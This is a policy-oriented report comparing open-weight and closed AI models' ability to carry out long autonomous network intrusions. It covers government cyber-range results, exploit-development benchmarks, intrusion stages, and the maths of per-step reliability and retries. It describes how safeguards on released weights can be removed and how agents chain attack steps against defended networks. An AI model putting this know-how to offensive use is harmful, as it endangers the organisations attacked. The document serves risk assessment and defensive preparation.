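# Open-weight and closed AI models in long-running cyberattacks

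## Open-weight models, closed models and long-running attacks

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight AI model. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output, so whoever has them has the working model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through a website, an app or a connection for other programs. People use both kinds mostly for writing, programming and office work, but a model that is good at repairing software also tends to be good at breaking into it. Government testers now measure how far a model can carry a cyberattack without human help.

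Some AI models have completed a long simulated cyberattack from start to finish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government testing bodies, states that four publicly released closed models had finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished it once in ten attempts. The capabilities of open-weight and closed models therefore overlap, although on average Kimi K3 stopped far short of the frontier closed models. Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use them.

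### What downloading the weights changes

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines, send no data back to the developer, train it further for a particular job, and pay only for computing. The developer cannot alter that copy or retire it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these as real benefits in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and they are the reason many companies and researchers prefer such models. Copies also multiply quickly. The page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the sharing site Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. (Downloads are not users, and many of them are automatic.)

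In practice, "anyone" means anyone who can buy or rent a powerful enough server. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's later model, is a file of about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight data-centre graphics cards.

Developers and newspapers often call these models "open source". People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) takes the term, in AI, to mean mainly open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This hardly matters for an attack, since an intruder can use a working model without knowing how it was trained. Licences also matter little, because a criminal running a model in private has no reason to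 respect their commercial terms. Kimi K3's licence, for example, permits use, modification and distribution but requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The developer of a closed model keeps much more control over it. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can screen requests, watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, fix a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model. It can also offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the public gets a model with filters on cybersecurity requests, while approved defenders get the same model without those filters, after identity checks and under monitoring. TecAdmin's *November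 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are also the same underlying model, and that verified organisations get the version with fewer safeguards.

Most of these controls end when a developer publishes the weights, and AISI stresses that the loss is permanent. Refusals learned in training remain in the published model, but determined users can remove them. In its assessment of Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) points out that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts.

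UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models before testing them, to measure the most the models could do. A closed model's score therefore reflects what its developer or an approved customer could do with it, which may be much more than a member of the public could. An open-weight model's score is closer to what anyone with the necessary hardware could do with it.

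### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To attack a network, or do any other job that needs more than one reply, it has to run in a loop as an agent. A person sets an objective, and the model writes an action, such as a command that lists the machines on a network. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next action based on that output, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or some limit stops it.

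The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and some form of memory. The harness and model can come from different companies. For example, Z.ai ran many of its own tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic. A poor harness can hold back a good model, so test results always reflect both.

Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. Z.ai capped one programming test at 600 turns of the loop and ten hours. AISI lets a model process up to 100 million tokens in each run of its simulated attacks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the limit is roughly 75 million words. Such caps can change how models compare. When OpenAI doubled the number of turns allowed on an exploit-building test from 300 to 600, the gap between two of its own models narrowed.

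A model cannot take in 100 million tokens at once. The text it can work from at any moment is its context, which in Z.ai's tests was limited to between 300,000 and one million tokens. Part of the 100 million is repeated text, because the harness usually resends the record so far at every turn, but a long attack can still produce more text than the context can hold. The usual solution is for the model to summarize its work and continue from the summary, or to keep notes in a file on which machines it has found, which passwords worked and what it has already tried. The model loses anything the summary leaves out unless it finds it again.

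### How an intrusion unfolds

Break-ins to computer networks differ in detail but follow the same general steps. The intruder begins with reconnaissance, learning which machines, services and people the target has. The intruder then gains a foothold on one machine or in one account, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The foothold seldom gives access to what the intruder is after, so the intruder next needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that machines use to recognise their users. The intruder uses these to move from machine to machine towards the objective, which may be a customer database to copy, files to encrypt for ransom, or the controls of industrial equipment.

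The middle of this sequence repeats. Each new machine exposes another part of the network, which the intruder has to explore and search for credentials before moving again. This repetition is the main reason intrusions take hours or days. Adding people does not shorten an intrusion very much, because the steps depend on one another. Nobody can log in to the fourth machine with a password stored on the third until someone has reached the third. Many attempts also fail, and the intruder must work out why. Human intruders also often go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms.

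AISI's simulated company network is a cyber range, a practice network with planted weaknesses. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. That excludes the work of breaking in, because the attack starts with the intruder already inside the network.

### Finding a flaw, building an exploit, running an operation

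Discussions of AI "hacking" often conflate several achievements that require different skills. Finding a flaw means identifying a mistake in software that might affect security. An exploit is code or input that uses the mistake to produce an effect the attacker wants, and many flaws never lead to one.

A case that OpenAI published in August 2026 shows the distance between them. Its model GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found a mistake in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 skipped a safety check, which let an attacker read and overwrite memory that should have been out of reach. But V8 keeps that memory in a sealed compartment, and escaping it generally takes a second flaw, which the model also found. Google has since repaired the vulnerability. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, divides this kind of work into ascending levels. The low levels are reaching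 the faulty code and making the program crash, and the top one is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

An exploit is only one of the tools an attacker may need. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes Linux exploits that researchers built with OpenAI's newer GPT‑6 Cyber. These exploits could give complete control of a machine to somebody who already has an ordinary account on it. An intruder would have to get that account first, and would then control only one machine. Running a whole operation means choosing such tools, putting them in order and recovering when they fail. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes cyber ranges as tests of this ability to chain skills together. An operation may also need no new exploit if the target has unpatched software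 or reused passwords. A model's rank on tests of exploit writing is therefore weak evidence of its rank on cyber ranges, and vice versa.

### The models compared

Ten models account for most of the comparisons between open and closed systems in long attacks.

| Model | Developer | Kind | Release | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | November 2025 | General public |
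| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | February 2026 | General public |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | April 2026 | Selected organisations, for defensive work |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | April 2026 | General public; looser versions for verified defenders |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | April 2026 | Anyone |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 | Anyone |
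| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 16 July 2026; weights 27 July | Anyone, with conditions for some large businesses |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 14 August 2026, to partners; weights by 4 September | Anyone, under Z.ai's own licence |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | From 3 September 2026 | Paying customers; the public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Closed | 5 November 2026 | A small group of approved security customers |

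AISI gives the release months of the two Opus models. In April 2026, it saw Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. The release month of DeepSeek V4-Pro is inferred from AISI's remark that Opus 4.5 came out five months earlier. Z.ai's comparisons use a later build of V4-Pro labelled 0813, presumably for 13 August, so two results for V4-Pro may not describe the same weights. OpenAI sets out the access levels for GPT-5.5, and its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives that model's levels. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* is dated 5 November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Mythos Preview was still closed to the general public in November 2026.

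Two of the open-weight models have two dates because they were not open at first. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own services for eleven days before publishing the full model. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the full release came on a Monday. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on a Friday in mid-August and gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article that ChinaTechNews reposted. Ding and Anderson date the release of GLM-5.3's weights to August, but Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, gives 4 September. A difference of days or weeks matters when the lag being measured is only a few months.

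By early December 2026, newer closed and open-weight models were out. TecAdmin dates Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 to 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and lists several Gemini 4 models from Google between those dates and shortly after. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers another new open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. American companies are also releasing open-weight models. Amazon has released its first, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), and Nvidia plans to release the first of its Nemotron 4 models early in 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

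However, the newest open-weight model is not necessarily the most dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot and Tencent deliberately reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models after the Chinese government signalled concern, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship (apparently Qwen4-Max, which TecAdmin lists as closed). If that continues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights nobody can recall, could remain the models of most interest to attackers for some time after better general-purpose models appear.

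### The gap as preparation time

AISI cares about the gap between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. New attack capabilities have so far appeared first in closed models, whose developers can restrict who uses them and for what. Until an open-weight model catches up, defenders with access can use the same capabilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. After that, the capabilities are available without the safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to prepare by investing in basic security and using AI in their defences.

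OpenAI reasons similarly when it writes that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". It sells the tools it recommends for this preparation, which is a reason to treat its urgency with some caution, but AISI, which sells no such tools, reaches a similar view.

How useful the window is depends on more than its length. The closed models' safeguards have to hold while it lasts. Defenders need access to the strong models, and a hospital or small manufacturer that is not among the organisations Anthropic selected for Mythos Preview cannot use that model to prepare. Flaws also stay open until somebody installs the fix, which is the slow part in many organisations. The window's length may also change, and AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

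Developers of open-weight models can also add a short delay before they publish the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. That delay lasted three weeks, counting from the announcement to the later of the two reported dates.

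## What a long attack requires of a model, and where a threshold could lie

Running a whole intrusion requires abilities besides writing exploits, and many of them have little to do with computer security.

### Cyber skill and staying power

During a long run, the agent must keep track of what it has learned, because a password from the second machine may only become useful at the ninth. It must choose among leads, since most machines on a network are dead ends. It must also notice when an action has failed, find another way forward, and check that an apparent success is real before building on it. "Staying power" is a convenient name for these abilities. A model lacks it if it can do every step separately but fails to string them together. This is different from lacking cyber skill, which means the model cannot do a step even with a fresh start and all the relevant facts.

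In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on eight simulated company networks and saw many failures of staying power. The agents spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness. On one network they broke into the company's internal wiki but missed credentials that led further in because they did not search it systematically. The security-testing company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, likewise attributes the model's remaining gap with the best closed models more to staying power than to cyber knowledge.

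The most detailed record of how agents go wrong comes from outside security. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by open-weight and closed models in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed anything wrong. When no error message alerted them, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In software engineering and computer use, 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

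Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests caught what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. An intrusion gives clear feedback on some mistakes but not others. A rejected password is obvious at once, but failing to open an important file produces no error message. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had already reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information.

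Agents also have trouble with memory. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes software agents that re-read files they had already processed, repeated commands that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries that crowded out useful text.

Some of these weaknesses may come from the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, argues that the harness increasingly determines whether a system completes a long task. If so, open-weight models could get better at long attacks without anyone training new weights. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under all four harnesses they examined, which suggests that the harness matters less. But the harnesses ran on different tasks, so this comparison is inconclusive.

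### The arithmetic of 32 steps

The simplest way to model a long attack is to assume that each step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. An attack with n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack, small differences in p make a large difference to the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
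|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

Retries can help just as much. If a step fails one time in ten and the agent can retry it once with the same odds, both attempts fail only one time in a hundred. One retry per step therefore raises each step's success rate from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 72%.

An attacker can also repeat whole runs. If a single run succeeds with probability s, at least one of k independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. If s is 10%, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. OpenAI gave a similar warning in December 2025, saying that models able to work longer on their own were making brute-force attacks possible, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

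The same reasoning applies to time. METR gives each model a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human for the model to complete it at a stated success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. On this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model that completes half of all tasks of a given length would reach 90% only on tasks about one seventh as long. If a model finished half of all attacks as long as AISI's, which takes an expert 20 hours, it would finish 90% only of those that take an expert about three hours.

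### Unequal steps and clustered failures

Real steps vary in difficulty. AISI's attack includes both routine reconnaissance and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, so the number of steps depends on how finely the testers divide the work.

Two models could each complete 7% of 32-step runs in different ways. A steady model might succeed 92% of the time at every step. An uneven model might succeed 99% of the time at 31 steps but only 10% of the time at the remaining one, perhaps because it can rarely write a particular exploit. One independent retry per step would raise the steady model's completion rate to 81%, but the uneven model's to only 19%. A human expert who supplied the missing exploit would raise the uneven model's rate to 73% and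 barely help the steady one, so the uneven model is much more dangerous in the hands of somebody with the right expertise.

Mistakes also come in clusters. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had just taken a correct step got the next one wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of this jump may come from pooling different runs, since a weak model on a hard task will make many mistakes in a row even if none causes the next. But one mistake may also lead to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models tend to make more errors when the text they are working from contains their own earlier errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that, in planning tests, agents rarely recovered from an early short-sighted choice unless they explicitly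 looked several moves ahead.

When errors cluster, more runs finish without any, but a model that starts making errors is less likely to recover. At the computer-use rates, about 11% of steps would be wrong on average over a long sequence. If those errors fell at random, only 2% of 32-step runs would have none; with clustering, about 18% would. *The Horizon Gap* describes this kind of split in a test where models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered.

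Retries also help much less if the agent misses some failures or does worse on its second attempt. The calculation above assumes that it does neither. It might instead notice only 60% of failures, or succeed on only 42% of retries. Rahman and colleagues measured similar rates for noticing a first mistake and recovering from a wrong step in computer use, although nobody has shown that they apply to hacking.

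| One retry per step, starting from 90% | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Agent notices every failure; retry succeeds 90% of the time | 72% |
| Agent notices 60% of failures; retry succeeds 90% of the time | 22% |
| Agent notices every failure; retry succeeds 42% of the time | 15% |
| Agent notices 60% of failures; retry succeeds 42% of the time | 8% |

Repeating whole runs also helps less than the formula suggests, because an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The scores in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* have the same pattern. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the simulated networks on an average attempt. Three independent attempts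 at that rate would complete 68% of the tasks at least once, but GPT-5.5 completed 44%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro averaged 12.2% per attempt and completed 19.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 32% expected under independence.

The value of repeated attempts therefore depends on whether the attacker keeps the same target. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts because it always succeeds against one network in ten and always fails against the rest. Ten runs against one randomly chosen network still have only a 10% chance of producing a success, while ten runs against ten different networks have a 65% chance, as the formula predicts. An attacker who can switch targets avoids much of the problem, unless the model lacks a skill that every target requires.

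These complications also make it risky to predict long attacks from short tasks. Ord no longer holds that the failure rate is constant, and Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. But Zhao argues that METR's success curve cannot establish this, because the long tasks that agents complete tend to be unusually easy. The average risk can therefore appear to fall with length even if it stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs suggests a rising risk for five frontier models in an older release of METR's data, under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer release, whether the risk appears to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is therefore unclear whether a model is more likely to fail in the tenth hour of an attack than in the first.

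### Four candidate thresholds

A claim that a model "can" carry out a long attack could mean that it has done so once, or that it can do so reliably, at a price worth paying, or against active defenders. Which of these matters depends on the attacker, because a criminal after money can choose among thousands of targets, while a state's intelligence service may need to get into one particular network.

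A single end-to-end completion proves that no step in that attack is beyond the model, but it is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a one in ten chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, while a model with a true rate of 20% has about a one in nine chance of failing all ten. Kimi K3 completed one of its ten runs, so its true rate is very uncertain, and a rival with no completions might be just as good. For the criminal, even a 1% rate could be enough if runs are cheap. The state learns less from a completion on a practice network, because its own target may contain a step that the practice network lacked.

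**Reliable completion.** Researchers increasingly measure consistency separately from capability, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, some of the time and never. A criminal has little need for an agent that succeeds every time, because the expected number of victims is the number of targets multiplied by the average success rate, even if failures are correlated. Reliability matters much more to the state, because a failed attempt may alert the target and spoil the next one. But the state also has skilled people who can step in when the agent gets stuck, so it may not need the model to finish alone.

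A threshold could lie where a model completes attacks often enough to make them profitable. If a successful attack earns V on average, each attempt costs c, and s is the success rate, attacks are profitable when s × V is greater than c. With invented figures of $10,000 for V and $100 for c, a criminal breaks even at a success rate of 1%. Costs include more than computing, since somebody still has to collect the ransom or sell the data and avoid arrest. Once attacks become profitable, criminals have a reason to launch as many as possible, so a small improvement in the model or a fall in prices could produce a large increase in attacks. Profitability is therefore the best candidate threshold for criminals, but it matters far less to a state that badly wants to get into one network.

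Active defenders make a long attack harder to complete because the risk of detection compounds across steps, as the risk of failure does. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the agent completes 32 steps 52% of the time. If each step also carries an independent 2% risk that defenders notice and shut the attack down, the chance falls to 27%. Retrying a failed step can help, but every extra attempt is another chance to be seen. Liu and colleagues found that their agents repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy systems that expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs. Criminals can look for networks that nobody is monitoring, but the networks that interest a state are more likely to have people monitoring them. For a state, the most relevant test is therefore whether a model can reliably get into a defended network, with expert help if necessary.

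### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical, which determine the safeguards a model needs. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.

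A model is Critical if, without human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of hardened (well-protected) systems that people rely on. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if, told only the broad aim, it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

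Because each level has these two alternative conditions, a model can reach High or Critical through exploit skill alone. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and, on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) was about finding flaws and building exploits, including a chain that escaped from a browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra may be equally good at long operations, but OpenAI did not need to show that to rate it Critical. The headline results Shao reports for the later GPT-6 Cyber are also counts of flaws and exploits.

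OpenAI lists "Long-range Autonomy" separately and defines it as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It is a research category, so OpenAI studies it but has not set a capability threshold for it. The cyber levels also don't specify how often a model must succeed or how much each success may cost. "Hardened" targets may well have defenders watching them, but neither level's definition requires the model to stay hidden. OpenAI's later explanation of High includes models that can meaningfully assist with "complex, stealthy" intrusions, although assisting requires less than carrying out the whole intrusion.

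The definitions may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### A gradual slope or a threshold

The danger may simply grow as models improve, without a real break at any of these lines. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can cause real harm without the most advanced models, and that mid-tier models can already give them a meaningful advantage. An attack that stops halfway may still yield valuable data, and a person can often supply the step that a model cannot manage. There is also no sign that all agents break down at the same task length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that agents controlling robots or simulated bodies can fail abruptly after a few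 actions, while web agents remain dependable over a similar number.

I think this view is mostly right about capability, but the chance of finishing a long attack can rise very steeply as per-step reliability improves. To raise the chance of completing 32 steps from 10% to 90%, a model's success rate per step has to rise from about 93% to 99.7%. A test with a few dozen short questions could easily miss that difference. An open-weight model could therefore score about the same as a closed one on single skills and still finish far fewer long attacks, and a modest improvement could then let it catch up quickly.

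Learning a single missing skill can also make a model's completion rate jump. If the uneven model described above became as good at its weak step as it is at the others, its completion rate on that network would rise from 7% to 72%. Other networks have different hard steps, so an average over many networks would rise more smoothly. This is a reason to distrust a threshold based on a single cyber range.

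The best argument for a threshold is that human labour limits the number of attacks until a model can work without help. If every attack needs an hour of an expert's help, an attacker can run only as many attacks as there are expert hours available. If the model needs no help, the limit is the supply of computers and worthwhile targets. Even a model with a low success rate could then cause much more harm than one that succeeds more often but still needs an expert.

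## Tests of single skills and of exploit development

Open-weight models come closest to closed ones on short tasks with a single target. Some of these tasks are security puzzles. Others require the model to build a working exploit for a known flaw, often in a web browser. On one hard test of this kind, the open-weight GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, then five months old, in September 2026.

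### Seventy short tasks

Besides running simulated networks, AISI tests models on what it calls narrow tasks, which cover skills such as exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, reverse engineering and breaking cryptography. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 it uses to compare new models with older ones, 18 require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task and can process 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of what AISI allows in its 32-step attack.

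GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both on average and at each of the four difficulty levels, though the expert level had only eight tasks and 40 attempts per model. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.5. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly understate their abilities.

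By then, the leading closed models had improved. On AISI's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in under eleven minutes that AISI thinks might take a human expert about 12 hours. A task that takes a person many hours can therefore be short for a model, giving it few chances to get off track.

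### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

Older tests of exploit writing usually stopped once a model had shown that a flaw was real, for example by crashing the program. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench to measure the steps after that. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExploitBench works and reports results for Anthropic's models.

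The test uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, all of which Google has since fixed. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that still contains it, along with the patch that fixes it. The patch shows where the flaw is, so the model does not have to find it. The model has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

Lee and Brumley divide this work into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The bottom tier is a crash and the top tier is arbitrary code execution. In between, the model has to read and overwrite memory inside V8's sandbox, a sealed compartment, then escape from it and take control of which instructions the program runs next (a control-flow hijack). An attacker who reaches the top tier controls only the V8 process, which in a browser amounts to one tab. Taking over the whole computer would require further flaws.

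A program does all the scoring, with no human or AI judge. For the lower tiers, it also runs the exploit against the repaired V8 and compares the results. For the higher tiers, it gives the exploit a challenge several times, with a different memory layout each time, so a model cannot pass by copying an address it saw earlier.

The results can be reported as the share of all capabilities a model reached or as the number of finished exploits. The first measure gives credit for partial progress, so a model can earn a respectable score without producing anything an attacker could use. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, and that models from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of six attempts.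 No other model achieved it on any flaw in the standard harness, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary harness.

Some of Mythos Preview's exploits were also unusually reliable, which matters because an attacker may get only one attempt. The publicly known exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and another specialist had privately discussed the approach it used and dismissed it as too complicated.

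### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against the closed models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores as the share of capabilities reached. It also includes CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems that CAISI assembled from a training platform at Arizona State University. In each problem, the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. CTF-Archive has no partial credit, and solving its problems is not the same as building an exploit for software that people use.

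| Model | Kind | ExploitBench: capabilities reached | CTF-Archive: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | No result | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% (from a separate report) | No result |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

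CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It ran the model on its own servers in a compressed form, apparently the one Z.ai serves to users, and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results in science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 still scored below all three closed models on both tests. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles (within the margin of error) but far lower on ExploitBench, so even among closed models, results on one test can't substitute for results on the other.

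The Kimi K3 figure comes from the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI later in July, which gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% instead of 21.4% and does not explain the change. A difference of two or three points between reports therefore means little. CAISI's published standard error of about one point is also probably too small. It matches what one would get by treating each capability in three full runs as independent, but results for capabilities on the same flaw tend to be correlated.

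Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but it finished no exploits. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 earned its points from less advanced capabilities, averaging about five out of 16 per flaw. An attacker who needs a complete exploit would get nothing usable from it on this test, although a human specialist might still save time by starting from its partial work.

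### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The results changed with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September 2026, reports Anthropic's tests of the model and concludes that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

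A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two models. The totals also don't show how many different flaws each model exploited. Presumably Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 could then have reached 50 successes by exploiting five flaws every time or 25 flaws twice each. The difference would matter to someone attacking one particular program.

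Mythos Preview's 14% success rate in September is compatible with its 21 exploited flaws out of 41 in May, because Anthropic counted attempts in September and flaws exploited at least once in May. At 14% per attempt, six independent attempts at each of 41 equally difficult flaws would exploit about 24 of them. The number of attempts also matters when comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, which produced no exploits. If Kimi K3 had GLM-5.3's success rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of producing none, even with only one attempt at each flaw. The gap therefore reflects a real difference in ability, unless differences in the test set-ups held Kimi K3 back.

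Anthropic also ran an internal test called Binary Exploitation, in which it counted full control-flow hijacks on 100 randomly selected tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash zero. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed on these tasks either. The difference between four successes and six is too small to rank the two models. Even four against zero is fairly weak evidence for any single pair, because if two equally good models solved four tasks between them, a given model would have solved all four about one time in sixteen. The case that GLM-5.3 is ahead of earlier open-weight models depends on all of these comparisons together.

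### Trials with human researchers

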